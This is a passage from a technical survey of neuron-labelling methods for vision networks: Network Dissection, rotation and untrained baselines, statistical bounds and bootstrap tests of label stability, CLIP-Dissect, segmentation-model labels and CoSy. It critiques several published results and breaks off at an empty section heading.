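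Each kind of bottleneck did best on the labels closest to its own training. With the Cityscapes classes, the bottleneck without concept labels, which was trained only to predict those classes, did best, raising AUiC from about 0.05 to almost 0.6 in a middle layer and from 0.1 to 0.6 in a late one. With Broden, the best was the concept-trained bottleneck, which had learned from an extended version of Broden and raised AUiC from under 0.05 to as much as 0.2 in late layers. AUiC therefore still depends on the concept list, even though it integrates over pass marks.

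The measure also reverses the bias towards wide layers. One of the original layers had 4,096 units, whereas a bottleneck might use about 20. If 20 units each contributed 0.6 and all others contributed nothing, AUiC would be 0.6 for a layer of 20 units and 0.003 for a layer of 4,096. Some of the reported gain may therefore come from having fewer unmatched units. AUiC also doesn't measure diversity, so a layer of 20 perfect road detectors would score 1.

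The fitted thresholds matter a great deal in ordinary layers. When Losch and colleagues replaced each unit's score at its best threshold with its average over all thresholds, the original layers kept only 3 to 10 per cent of their AUiC, while the bottlenecks without concept labels, whose units output only 0 or 1, kept about 94 per cent. AUiC also uses the same images to choose a unit's threshold and concept and to score the match. Some of the score may therefore be luck, so AUiC needs a baseline, as a count at a fixed mark does.

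### Rotating the units

A baseline shows what the same procedure produces when the property of interest is missing. The best-known one tests whether individual units are more interpretable than random weighted combinations of units. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) suggested that they are not. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the images that most strongly activated a single unit shared a recognisable feature, such as a diagonal stroke, but so did the images that scored highest on a random combination. If every combination is equally interpretable, we learn nothing particular about how the network organises its features by labelling a single unit.

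Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. At each position, the layer outputs 256 numbers, one per unit. They multiplied these by a random orthogonal matrix $Q$, which produces 256 new numbers, each a different weighted sum of the old ones. As a small example, suppose there are two units, one that detects dogs and one that detects lamps, and the analyst rotates them by 45 degrees.

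| Content at the position | Dog unit | Lamp unit | New unit 1: (lamp + dog)/√2 | New unit 2: (lamp − dog)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10 | 0 | 7.1 | −7.1 |
| Lamp | 0 | 10 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

New unit 1 responds equally to dogs and lamps, so it matches neither label well. New unit 2 still detects lamps. The two new values together determine the two old ones, so no information is lost. With 256 units, each new unit mixes all the old ones, typically with weights of about 1/16, so the new units are much less likely to include a clean detector.

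The rotated layer had 80 per cent fewer unique detectors. Partial rotations caused smaller losses, which grew as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on an AlexNet trained on scenes and on one trained on objects, and the number of unique detectors dropped in both.

The loss cannot be due to missing information, since the later layers could undo the rotation exactly. Zhou and colleagues also retrained the layers above the rotated layer from scratch to check whether a network could learn from it. The network reached 51.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 51.9 per cent after the same retraining without a rotation.

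This rules out two explanations of the original count. One is that the probe images, long concept list and low pass mark, which were the same for the rotated layer, would produce as many matches for any 256 units. The other is that any layer with enough information to classify scenes must have that many detectors. The remaining fifth is a rough estimate of how many unique detectors to expect from arbitrary directions in this layer. It does not mean that a fifth of the original labels are wrong, because some rotated units may genuinely respond to a concept.

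The experiment also suggests why random combinations had looked interpretable. One of the rotated units Zhou and colleagues found appeared to be a consistent head detector from its top images, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best original head unit's. The top images alone would not have shown this difference.

### Where the rotation result may not hold

The 80 per cent figure comes from one layer of AlexNet, and newer networks can behave differently. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) reports that rotating a layer away from its original units tended to increase the percentage of interpretable units inside the residual blocks of a ResNet-50 and in ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network.

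The two results do not directly contradict each other, because a rotated layer could have more passing units but fewer unique detectors if many of its units matched the same few concepts. Even so, an analyst cannot assume that the units of a new network are special just because AlexNet's were, so each study has to include the test.

Training choices may also affect how well units line up with concepts. Bau and colleagues found considerably fewer detectors in an AlexNet trained with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, although its accuracy was slightly higher (50.5 per cent against 50.0). They suspect that batch normalisation makes it easy for the network to rotate its features as it learns. If so, a network with a lower count could have the same features spread over different directions. Three AlexNets trained from different random starting weights had similar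 numbers of detectors, so chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the drop.

### Why rotation does not validate the labels

A drop in the count after rotation shows that the original directions, as a set, match the listed concepts better than random directions do, as one would expect if training had aligned features with units. It does not test whether any individual label is correct, such as "horse" for unit 239.

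Suppose every aeroplane unit had the label "runway" because the concept list lacked "aeroplane". The units would still overlap with runways more than random mixtures of units would, so rotation would still reduce the count. Similarly, rotation might well reduce the number of detectors on both ADE20k and Pascal in the network that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested. This would appear to support both sets of labels, even though the two sets often disagree.

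Rotation also doesn't show what a unit does in the network. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* argues that a unit represents a concept only if removing the unit also impairs the network's use of that concept. It cites follow-up experiments in which removing units reduced performance on the affected class by an average of about 8 per cent, and by 50 per cent in an extreme case. The count can also fall without hurting the network's performance, since the rotated AlexNet classified scenes just as well with a fifth as many unique detectors.

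### Untrained networks

Another baseline is an untrained network, which has the same architecture and sees the same images but has random weights. Bau and colleagues included an untrained AlexNet in their comparisons. It came last, but they give no figure for it in the text. If a trained network has many more detectors than an untrained one, the extra detectors cannot come only from the architecture and regularities in the images, such as neighbouring pixels having similar colours.

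Snapshots taken during training support this. Object and part detectors began to appear in an AlexNet trained on scenes after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images, or roughly one pass through the training set. The probe images and settings stayed the same, so the change must have come from the network. A unit's label can also change as the network learns. Zhou and colleagues describe two units that first detected roads and later detected cars and aeroplanes.

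La Rosa and colleagues examined which kinds of label untrained networks receive rather than how many. Every activation range in their untrained networks had colour-based default labels. In the trained ResNet18, the lowest range also had such labels, but the highest did not. The labels for the strongest activations are therefore not merely what the search returns for random responses, though this remains the most likely explanation for the labels of the weakest activations. Analysts could screen individual labels by treating any that are common in an untrained copy of the network as uninformative.

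La Rosa and colleagues used combined labels and wide activation ranges, so their defaults might differ from those for single labels at Network Dissection's threshold. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one cannot show whether single units are special, because the trained layer could have many more detectors both before and after rotation.

### Setting the mark with a baseline

To measure directly how many units pass by accident, which neither baseline does, an analyst can pair each image's activation maps with the label masks of another randomly chosen image and repeat the whole procedure. This breaks only the link between what a unit responds to and what is in the picture, and keeps the sizes of the regions, the length of the concept list and tendencies such as floors being near the bottom of photographs.

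The analyst can also use the shuffled scores to replace the arbitrary pass mark of 0.04, for example by choosing the lowest mark at which no more than 1 per cent of units pass after shuffling. Because IoU depends so heavily on a concept's size, a separate mark for each group of similarly sized concepts would be better still. Such a mark would have a stated error rate, but it would only guard against chance, so a unit that responds to runways would still pass as an aeroplane detector.

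The pass mark also affects how far the count drops between the trained layer and any baseline. At a mark of 0.001, almost every unit might pass both before and after rotation, and at 0.5 perhaps none would. The 80 per cent loss in AlexNet is therefore specific to a mark of 0.04. Plotting the number of unique detectors against the mark for the trained, rotated, untrained and shuffled versions of a layer would show whether the trained layer has more at every mark or only near 0.04.

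## Measuring how stable the labels are

A unit that scores above a well-chosen threshold could still get a different label from another set of similar images. Its label is the concept with the highest of about 1,200 scores, each measured on a limited number of images, so a few unusual images can determine which concept scores highest. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng work out how large this sampling error can be and propose a way to check individual labels for it.

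Yan and colleagues treat labelling a unit as machine learning in reverse. Ordinary training searches for a network that fits fixed labels on a sample of images, while Network Dissection searches for a concept that fits a unit in a fixed network. A trained network usually does better on its training images than on new ones, and a label can likewise fit a unit better on the probe images than on others. Learning theory can bound the gap in a network's performance, and Yan and colleagues adapt its methods to the gap in a label's fit.

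### A bound on the error

Let $s(c)$ be the true similarity between a unit and concept $c$, meaning the score on an unlimited supply of images of the same kind, and let $\hat{s}(c)$ be the score measured on the probe dataset. For a single concept chosen in advance, let $r(\delta)$ be an error that the measurement reaches with probability at most δ:

$$P\big(|\hat{s}(c) - s(c)| \geq r(\delta)\big) \leq \delta$$

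But the analyst picks the concept after seeing the scores, so the limit has to hold for every concept on the list $C$ at once. The union bound makes this possible. It states that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. If each of the $|C|$ concepts has a probability of at most $\delta/|C|$ of exceeding its limit, the probability that any of them does is at most δ. With probability at least $1-\delta$, therefore,

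$$|\hat{s}(c) - s(c)| \leq r\!\left(\frac{\delta}{|C|}\right) \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in } C$$

This also limits how much worse the chosen label $\hat{c}$ can be than the truly best one, $c^*$. Writing $r$ for the limit above,

$$s(\hat{c}) \;\geq\; \hat{s}(\hat{c}) - r \;\geq\; \hat{s}(c^*) - r \;\geq\; s(c^*) - 2r$$

The middle step holds because the chosen label has the highest measured score.

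The argument assumes that the concept list is finite and that the images are independent draws from one distribution. According to the paper's project page, the score must also lie between 0 and 1. The argument also treats the unit's activation threshold as fixed, whereas Network Dissection estimates it from the same images.

The size of $r$ depends on the score. With $n$ images, of which a share ρ contain the concept, the rates are

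$$r_{\text{accuracy}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} \qquad r_{\text{AUC}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)n}} \qquad r_{\text{IoU}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n_\cup}}$$

The rate for accuracy comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. The rate for IoU comes from applying the same inequality to a smaller sample, the $n_\cup$ images where the unit is active, the concept is present, or both. IoU is the share of these images where both are true.

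The terms in the IoU denominator are counts of images, both in the formula above and in the paper's appendix. The paper's table of rates defines them as fractions of the dataset, which cannot be right. The limit on the error would then be at least 1.36 at 95 per cent confidence, however many images the analyst collected, and no IoU can be wrong by more than 1.

*A Large Deviation Bound for the Area Under the ROC Curve*, by Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues, gives the rate for AUC. If a fraction $\rho$ of the $n$ images contain the concept, replacing one of those images can change the AUC by up to $1/(\rho n)$, which is large when the concept is rare. For the same guaranteed error, AUC needs $1/(\rho(1-\rho))$ times as many images as accuracy. This factor is 4 for a concept in half of the images and about 1,000 for a concept in one image out of 1,000.

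### How many images an IoU needs

Suppose an analyst uses Broden's 1,197 concepts and wants every IoU for a unit to be within 0.02 of its true value, with 95 per cent confidence. The number of images that show the concept or activate the unit must then be

$$n_\cup = \frac{\ln(2 \times 1{,}197 / 0.05)}{2 \times 0.02^2} \approx 13{,}500$$

Other sample sizes give the following limits.

| Images with the unit or the concept | Largest error in IoU |
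|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 |
| 13,500 | 0.02 |
| 53,900 | 0.01 |

An error of 0.02 is half of Network Dissection's pass mark of 0.04. A unit with a measured IoU of 0.05 could have a true IoU anywhere from 0.03 to 0.07, so we can confirm from the bound that a unit passes only if its measured IoU is above 0.06. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take 53,900 images in which the unit is active or the concept appears, or 85 per cent of Broden.

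Broden accepts labels with as few as ten images, and the IoU for a concept that rare cannot be both high and precisely measured. Nearly all of the 13,500 images needed for a precise measurement would activate the unit but lack the concept, so the IoU, counted over images, could be no higher than 10/13,500 = 0.0007. If the unit were on in only 20 images, including all ten with the concept, the IoU would be 0.5, but the guaranteed bound on its error would be 0.52.

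The number of images needed grows only with the logarithm of the length of the concept list. Testing one concept chosen in advance would take about 4,600 images, and testing a list of 20,000 English words would take about 17,000. Covering all 256 units of a layer at once with the 1,197 concepts would take about 20,400.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends testing a label on different images from those used to choose it. One advantage is that each unit then has only one label to test, fixed beforehand, so about 4,600 relevant images are enough for that unit under the bound.

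These numbers are worst cases because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable outcome, a score near 0.5, and an IoU near 0.04 varies much less. A normal approximation with the same correction for 1,197 concepts gives about 1,600 images instead of 13,500. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) reports a similar improvement for a related estimate of AUC. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's, which accounts for variance, slowed the growth of the error for rare classes from $1/\rho$ to $1/\sqrt{\rho}$.

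The bound also counts images, whereas Network Dissection adds up pixels, which cannot simply replace images as the samples. About 80 images contain 13,500 cells of AlexNet's activation maps, but these provide far less evidence than 13,500 separate photographs because neighbouring cells respond to mostly the same part of an image. A pixel count also gives large objects more weight, so a few close-ups of buses could determine most of the score for "bus". For Network Dissection, 13,500 is therefore only a rough guide to the number of images needed, and the bound's guarantee does not apply.

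### Common and rare concepts

Yan and colleagues tested the rates on simulated data, where the true similarity is known. They generated 1,000 random datasets of each size and recorded the 95th percentile of the error. The unit was on in 5 per cent of the images, and the concept was either common or rare. The paper gives the first three rows below, and the others follow from them.

| | Common concept | Rare concept |
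|---|---|---|
| Images with the concept | 5% | 0.1% |
| Images with the unit on | 5% | 5% |
| Images with both | 3% | 0.09% |
| True accuracy | 0.960 | 0.951 |
| True IoU | 0.43 | 0.018 |
| Images with either, out of 10,000 | 700 | 501 |
| Standard error of IoU with 10,000 images | 0.019 | 0.006 |
| Standard error as a share of the IoU | 4% | 33% |

Accuracy settled fastest for both concepts. For the common concept, AUC came next, ahead of IoU, recall and precision, which were similar to one another. For the rare concept, AUC and precision did much worse than IoU and recall. Precision (which the paper calls recall) depends only on the images that contain the concept, and a sample of 10,000 images includes only about ten with the rare concept.

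IoU has a small error for the rare concept partly because it has little room to vary. The concept is in 0.1 per cent of the images and the unit is on in 5 per cent, so the IoU cannot exceed 0.02. An error of 0.006 is small on a scale from 0 to 1, but it is a third of a true score of 0.018 and could easily change the order of two rare concepts.

Accuracy converges quickly even though it barely reflects how well a label fits the unit, so fast convergence does not prove that a score is valid. The accuracies of the two concepts differ by less than 0.01, although one matches the unit far better by IoU. Even a concept that never appeared in any image would have an accuracy of 0.95.

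A further simulation tested the choice among 1,000 concepts with frequencies from 0.01 to 10 per cent. It measured how far the chosen concept's true similarity fell below the best available. For every score, this shortfall shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as the theory predicts, so using four times as many images roughly halves it.

The error in AUC fell much faster for the output units of a ResNet-50, scored against the classes they were trained to predict, than for the simulated units. Yan and colleagues suspect this is because these output units separate their classes so well. Units in hidden layers may not separate concepts as well.

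### Resampling the probe dataset

The bound applies to any unit, so it cannot show which labels in a particular layer are unstable. To find these, Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that simulates collecting new data by resampling the existing data.

The analyst draws images at random from the probe dataset, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new dataset is as large as the original. Some images then occur several times, and about 37 per cent do not occur. The analyst labels the unit using this new dataset and repeats the process 100 times. The share of runs in which the unit receives a given label measures that label's stability.

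Finally, the analyst turns these shares into a set of plausible labels, adding labels from most to least frequent until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs. Suppose a unit is labelled "bus" in 70 runs, "van" in 18, "truck" in 9 and "tent" in 3. "Bus" and "van" account for only 88 runs, so the analyst also adds "truck", which brings the total to 97. The size of the set alone is a poor measure of stability, because alternating between "bus" and "van" is less of a concern than alternating between "bus" and "tent".

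The scores of labels with few images can vary especially widely from run to run, because resampling changes how many of their images are included. A label with 10 images in the original dataset usually has between 4 and 16 in a resampled one, counting repeats.

The procedure takes less computation than 100 separate analyses, because the network needs to process each image only once. With CLIP-Dissect, which uses another model's outputs instead of human annotations, 100 resamples added about 30 per cent to the running time. For Network Dissection, an analyst could store each image's overlap and union for every pair of unit and concept, then add them up with new weights for each resample.

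The next table compares the two methods on three networks. Set size here is the number of labels needed to cover 90 per cent of the runs.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with the most frequent label, Network Dissection | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| Runs with the most frequent label, CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Average set size, Network Dissection | 2.08 | 1.34 | 6.99 |
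| Average set size, CLIP-Dissect | 3.11 | 5.93 | 5.61 |

Network Dissection was more stable on the ResNet-50, and much more so on the vision transformer. Yan and colleagues suggest that it benefits from using a concept's location in the image, but this cannot be the whole explanation, since it was the less stable method on ConvNeXt. Perhaps few ConvNeXt units match any Broden concept well, so many candidate labels have nearly equal scores. That would fit the earlier finding that rotating a ConvNeXt layer tended to make more of its units interpretable.

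The ConvNeXt figure is low enough to undermine a published list of labels. The chance that two resampled datasets give a unit the same label is at most the frequency of that unit's most common label, so on average they would agree for at most 28 per cent of units. The labels that enter a count may be more stable than this if the average includes units that score below 0.04.

Stability does not show that a label is right, however. A method that gave every unit the label "thing" would be perfectly stable.

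An analyst can apply the same resampling to the count by recording how many units pass and how many unique detectors appear in each run. A unit with an IoU of 0.045 and a standard error of 0.006 would pass the 0.04 threshold in about 80 per cent of runs. If a layer has many such units, reporting its total as a single number overstates how certain it is.

### What the set of labels guarantees

The paper also states a theorem about how likely the set is to contain the right concept. The probabilities of a right and a wrong label are swapped between the sum in the theorem and the sum in its appendix proof, so it is safer to derive the result again.

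Let $K$ be the number of runs, $t$ the number that the set has to cover, and $p$ an upper limit on the probability that a single run gives the wrong label. If the right concept is missing from the set, every run that the set covers must have given a wrong label. There must then be at least $t$ wrong runs. If the runs are independent, the number of wrong runs follows a binomial distribution in the worst case, and so

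$$P(c^* \in S) \;\geq\; \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \binom{K}{i} p^i (1-p)^{K-i}$$

where $S$ is the set. With $K = 100$ and $t = 95$, the three versions give these lower limits.

| Probability that a run is wrong | Derived here | Theorem as printed | Appendix as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | above 0.999 | 0.95 | close to 0 |
| 0.10 | above 0.999 | 0.02 | close to 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.94 | close to 0 | 0.02 |
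| 0.95 | 0.38 | close to 0 | 0.44 |

The printed theorem is true but much weaker than it needs to be. The appendix version cannot be right, because its guarantee improves as the runs become less reliable. The derived limit is high even when 90 per cent of runs are wrong, because the right concept is certain to be included in the set if it wins only six of the 100 runs.

The result depends on three assumptions. The right concept has to be on the list. Its true similarity also has to exceed that of every other concept by some margin Δ. If every measured score is within Δ/2 of its true value, the right concept still comes first, and $p$ is the value for which

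$$r\!\left(\frac{p}{|C|}\right) = \frac{\Delta}{2}$$

For IoU with 13,500 relevant images and 1,197 concepts, a margin of 0.04 gives a $p$ of about 0.05. With a margin of 0.02, the formula gives a value far above 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Few units are likely to have a margin of 0.04. The average best IoU in the ResNet18 that La Rosa and colleagues dissected was 0.05, and a unit with that score would reach the margin only if its next-best concept scored 0.01 or less. Near-synonyms such as "cushion" and "pillow" may have almost no margin.

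The remaining assumption, that the runs are independent, does not hold for the bootstrap, because all 100 runs resample the same original images. If those images favour "van" over "bus", most resampled datasets will too. In the extreme case where every run repeats the original label, the set contains only that label, so it includes the correct one with probability $1-p$, regardless of the number of runs. With a $p$ of 0.05, that probability is 95 per cent, whereas the formula gives near-certainty.

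Each independent run would need a new dataset. Splitting Broden into 100 separate parts would satisfy the independence assumption, but each part would have only about 630 images, and most scenes would be missing from most parts.

### What resampling cannot reveal

The most serious limit of the bootstrap is that every resampled dataset contains only images from the original. If ADE20k has few images of buses, so will its resamples. The ADE20k labels that changed on Pascal in the experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues could therefore have looked stable under a bootstrap of ADE20k alone.

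A bootstrap would also reproduce labelling errors in every run, whatever their source. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a check of 170 concepts in a version of Broden repackaged as cropped images, to find concepts that an image-and-text model had trouble recognising. Manual inspection of the worst ones showed that many of the images were wrongly labelled, and 27 of the concepts were dropped. The repackaging may have caused some of the errors.

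A guarantee against small changes in the data would not solve this either. *Certified Circuits* gives such a guarantee for circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a task in a network. The method searches for a circuit on many random subsets of the data and keeps only the components whose role is stable. The resulting circuit is guaranteed not to change under a limited number of edits to the dataset. Moving from ADE20k to Pascal replaces every image, which is far more than any such guarantee covers.

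Bolukbasi and colleagues offer one reason why the patterns they found in BERT changed from one text collection to another. A simple classifier could identify which of the four collections a sentence came from using the model's outputs, so each collection covered a different part of what the model can represent. They call patterns that hold in only one of these parts "dataset-level concepts".

A cross-dataset version of the bootstrap would resample each dataset separately and compare the resulting labels. Let $a_c$ be the share of runs on dataset A in which a unit gets label $c$, and $b_c$ the same share on dataset B. The chance that a run on A and a run on B agree is $\sum_c a_c b_c$, and the chance that two runs on A agree is $\sum_c a_c^2$. In this invented example, a unit gets the following labels.

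| Label | Share of runs on A | Share of runs on B |
|---|---|---|
| pool table | 0.9 | 0 |
| horse | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| cow | 0 | 0.2 |

Labels from two runs on dataset A agree 82 per cent of the time, and labels from two runs on dataset B agree 68 per cent of the time, but labels from a run on A and a run on B agree only 8 per cent of the time. Sampling error within either dataset is too small to explain this drop, so the choice of dataset must affect the labels.

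A fair comparison would need a single concept list with synonyms merged, and enough images of each concept in every dataset. The analyst would also have to draw the same number of images from each dataset and use the same activation threshold $T_k$ throughout. A classifier like the one used on BERT could check beforehand whether the datasets differ in the network's activations. If it cannot tell the datasets apart, agreement between their labels is little extra evidence that the labels are stable.

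Extending the guarantee to untested datasets would be much harder. It would require a random sample of all the datasets an analyst might have used, but researchers use the few that have suitable labels. With two datasets, redrawing whole datasets gives only three combinations: the first twice, the second twice, or one of each. Until many more datasets share a vocabulary, an analyst can say only that a unit kept its label on the datasets tested, and should name those datasets.

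## Replacing the labelled dataset

Many of the problems described so far come from relying on hand-labelled photographs. Such datasets are expensive, so an analyst rarely has a second one, and the images and the concept list cannot be chosen separately. Several newer methods do without hand labels, but they still need images and a person or a model to judge what the images show.

| Method | Images | Concept list | Judge of what an image shows |
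|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden | Broden's labels | human annotators |
| Segmentation model | any photographs | the model's own labels | the segmentation model |
| Image-text model | any photographs | any list of words | the image-text model |
| Generated images | pictures made from the label | any phrase | the image generator |
| Image comparison | any photographs | none | people or a model of visual similarity |

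### Labels from a segmentation model

A segmentation model predicts labels for every pixel of a photograph. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used these predictions instead of human masks to dissect VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on the scenes in Places365. Their probe images were Places365 photographs that had not been used to train the network, and they matched its training data much more closely than Broden does. Bau, Zhu and colleagues kept the pass mark of 0.04 but doubled τ to 0.01, so concepts covering between 0.04 per cent and 25 per cent of the pixels could pass.

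The 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 93 concepts: 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The layer two steps earlier matched 70 concepts, with fewer objects (28) but slightly more parts (25). These totals are not comparable with counts from Broden because the images, masks, threshold and concept list all changed.

The new list has 335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours, but no scenes or textures. Bau and colleagues created 1,340 of the parts by adding the top, bottom, left and right half of each object's bounding box. A unit that responds to chair legs could therefore match "bottom of chair" even if no annotator had outlined a chair leg.

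This method lets the analyst use any photographs, but the concept list is still tied to ADE20K because the segmentation model was trained on it. The model also makes mistakes. Its average IoU with human labels is 23.4 per cent for objects, 28.8 per cent for parts and 54.2 per cent for materials. (Colour labels come directly from pixel values.) Suppose buses cover 1,000 pixels, and the model labels 400 of those pixels as bus, along with 700 pixels of other things. Its IoU for buses is then 400/1,700 = 0.24, close to the average for objects. Three different units would score as follows.

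| Where the unit is on | IoU with the real buses | IoU with the model's masks |
|---|---|---|
| All bus pixels and nothing else | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| A random half of the bus pixels | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Exactly the pixels that the model marks | 0.24 | 1.00 |

A perfect unit can score no higher than the segmentation model, so it would fail for any concept on which the model's IoU is 0.04 or less. The problem in the last row is more worrying, because a unit's score rises when it makes the same mistakes as the model. This could easily happen when both networks learned from photographs of scenes.

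Checking a unit on images that people have labelled guards against such shared errors. Unit 150 had an IoU of 0.09 with the model's masks for "airplane". Bau and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, which has two classes of aeroplane. A threshold on the unit's peak activation separated those classes from the others with 85.6 per cent balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50. This supports the label for one unit, but is little evidence about the other 92 concepts.

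Segmentation models can also label images that no annotator has seen. Bau and colleagues dissected a network that generates pictures of kitchens by using the same model to label the pictures it generated.

### Labels from any list of words

*CLIP-Dissect*, which served earlier to compare probe datasets, also removes the link between the images and the concept list. CLIP, the image-text model it relies on, converts images and phrases into vectors that point in similar directions when an image fits a phrase. The method has three steps:

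1. Compute the inner product of every probe image's vector with every word's vector.
2. Run the probe images through the network under study and record each unit's average activation on each image.
3. Give each unit the word that best fits the images that activate it most.

In the last step, *CLIP-Dissect* uses a score based on mutual information. Let $B_k$ be the images that most strongly activate unit $k$, and $P(t \mid B_k)$ the probability, according to CLIP, that word $t$ describes all of them. The score is

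$$\text{score}(t,k) = \log P(t \mid B_k) - \log P(t)$$

where $P(t)$ is the average of $P(t \mid B_j)$ over all units $j$ in the layer. The preferred version uses the top 100 images and gives slightly less weight to those further down the ranking.

Subtracting the second term keeps a word that suits almost any image from becoming the label for every unit. It also makes a unit's score depend on the other units in its layer, unlike IoU. If all the units in a layer responded to exactly the same dog pictures, $P(t \mid B_k)$ would equal $P(t)$ for every unit, and "dog" would score 0 for all of them. Network Dissection could label all of those units as dog detectors and count one unique detector.

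The choice of similarity score matters even more here than in Network Dissection. When the researchers labelled the output units of an ImageNet classifier, the score above gave the right class name for an average of 77 per cent of units across four sets of probe images. Plain cosine similarity between activations and CLIP's values gave the right name for 10 per cent.

The word list also affects how accurate the labels are. The researchers measured how similar each label was in meaning to the correct class name, with 1 being identical. With the same images, the average similarity was 0.42 for Broden's vocabulary, 0.53 for the 20,000 most common English words and 0.97 for a list of the class names themselves. An analyst who doesn't know what a hidden unit responds to can't choose such a list.

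In the one direct comparison, working without human labels did not reduce accuracy. Both methods used Broden's images and vocabulary to name the output units of a scene classifier. *CLIP-Dissect* named 58 per cent of the units correctly, and Network Dissection, which uses the labels, named 44 per cent. However, the test puts Network Dissection at a disadvantage because output units have no activation map.

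*CLIP-Dissect* can find concepts that are missing from the probe images. With probe images from CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs or birds, it correctly named 46 of 118 output units for dog breeds and 22 of 59 for bird species. It identified two heron units from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. The IoU for these labels would have been 0. But an analyst could not have confirmed the labels from the pictures, and a hidden unit has no class name to check a label against.

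CLIP's associations can also mislead. In the paper's examples from early layers, a unit labelled "zebra" probably detects stripes, and one labelled "underwater" probably detects blue. Another unit responds to white backgrounds, which the method missed. A unit that nobody could interpret was labelled "music". One of the 20,000 candidate words always scores highest, so counting concept-labelled units still requires a minimum score.

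The researchers used human ratings to set the cutoff score for counting a unit as interpretable. Two evaluators judged whether a unit's label matched its ten most activating images, giving 1 for yes, 0.5 for maybe and 0 for no. The researchers then chose 0.16, the lowest cutoff at which the units that passed had an average rating of at least 0.75. By this standard, 69.7 per cent of units in a ResNet-18 trained on scenes and 77.8 per cent in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet were interpretable.

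This threshold is better justified than an IoU threshold of 0.04, but the units below it still averaged 0.53, so many of their labels were acceptable. By the formula above, a score of 0.16 means that the word fits the unit's images only about 17 per cent better than it fits the images of the layer's average unit. The same threshold could therefore be easier to reach in a varied layer than in a repetitive one. *From Colors to Classes* (2025), which applies *CLIP-Dissect* to vision transformers, uses an adaptive threshold instead.

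*CLIP-Dissect* ignores where in the image a unit responds. Open-vocabulary segmentation models can restore this information because they mark the pixels that fit a written description, even one absent from their training. La Rosa and Gilpin use such masks to label units with combinations of concepts. Their method works with any open-vocabulary segmentation model and lets the analyst choose how fine the concepts should be, but the segmentation model's mistakes carry over into the labels.

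### Testing a label on generated images

An analyst can also test a label on images generated from it. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) gives a proposed label to an image generator, which typically produces 50 pictures. It then runs these pictures and a control set of natural photographs through the network and compares the unit's average activation on the two sets. If the label is right, the generated pictures should activate the unit more.

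One score, concept AUC, is the chance that a generated picture activates the unit more than a control photograph. The other is the unit's mean activation on the generated pictures minus its mean on the control photographs, divided by the standard deviation on the control photographs. For output units of four ImageNet classifiers, the correct class names had average AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99, and random class names had averages between 0.44 and 0.49.

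Generated images make it possible to test a label for which no dataset has photographs, but the result then depends on how well the generator can draw the concept. Kopf and colleagues compared two generators and five prompts. Prompts for close-ups worked best for ImageNet's objects, while a plain "photo of" worked better for scenes. The labelling method MILAN produces descriptions such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", and its average AUC never exceeded 0.65. These labels may be poor, but they are also hard to draw. For the same reason, low scores in early layers don't prove that the labels there are wrong.

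A more serious objection is that a prompt is an incomplete label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* classifies CoSy as a method that generates new inputs and treats the prompts as their labels, and both of CoSy's scores often fail the paper's missing-labels test. A picture generated from the prompt "dog" also shows a pet and an animal, but it is labelled only as a dog, and nobody marks which control photographs contain dogs or other pets.

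This favours labels that are too specific. Suppose a unit responds equally to all pets, and pets appear in 10 per cent of the control photographs. A generated image of any pet then activates the unit more than the 90 per cent of photographs without pets do, and more than about half of the rest, so the AUC is 0.95. For comparison, the last column gives the IoU on a fully labelled dataset in which terriers appear in 1 per cent of images, dogs in 6 per cent and animals in 25 per cent.

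| Label | Generated pictures that show a pet | Concept AUC | IoU with complete labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| terrier | 100% | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| dog | 100% | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| pet | 100% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| animal | 40% | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The generated pictures show that the label "animal" is too broad, but they cannot distinguish "pet" from "terrier". An analyst could reduce this problem by also generating pictures of neighbouring concepts. If pictures of cats activate a supposed terrier unit as strongly as pictures of terriers do, the label "terrier" is too narrow.

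CoSy tests labels that another method has proposed, so it doesn't produce a count on its own. When Kopf and colleagues used it to compare labelling methods, the best method depended on the score. For two ResNet-50s and a DenseNet161, INVERT's labels scored slightly higher on AUC and *CLIP-Dissect*'s on the difference in means. INVERT chooses its labels by AUC, which may explain its lead on that score.

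A labelling method could gain a similar advantage by using generated images. *LINE* (2026) generates pictures of candidate concepts while searching for a label, and its evaluation uses CoSy. If the search and the test use the same generator, or generators that tend to produce similar pictures, a label could do well because it suits those typical pictures. Natural photographs of the concept, where they exist, would be a more independent test.

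### Scores without concept words

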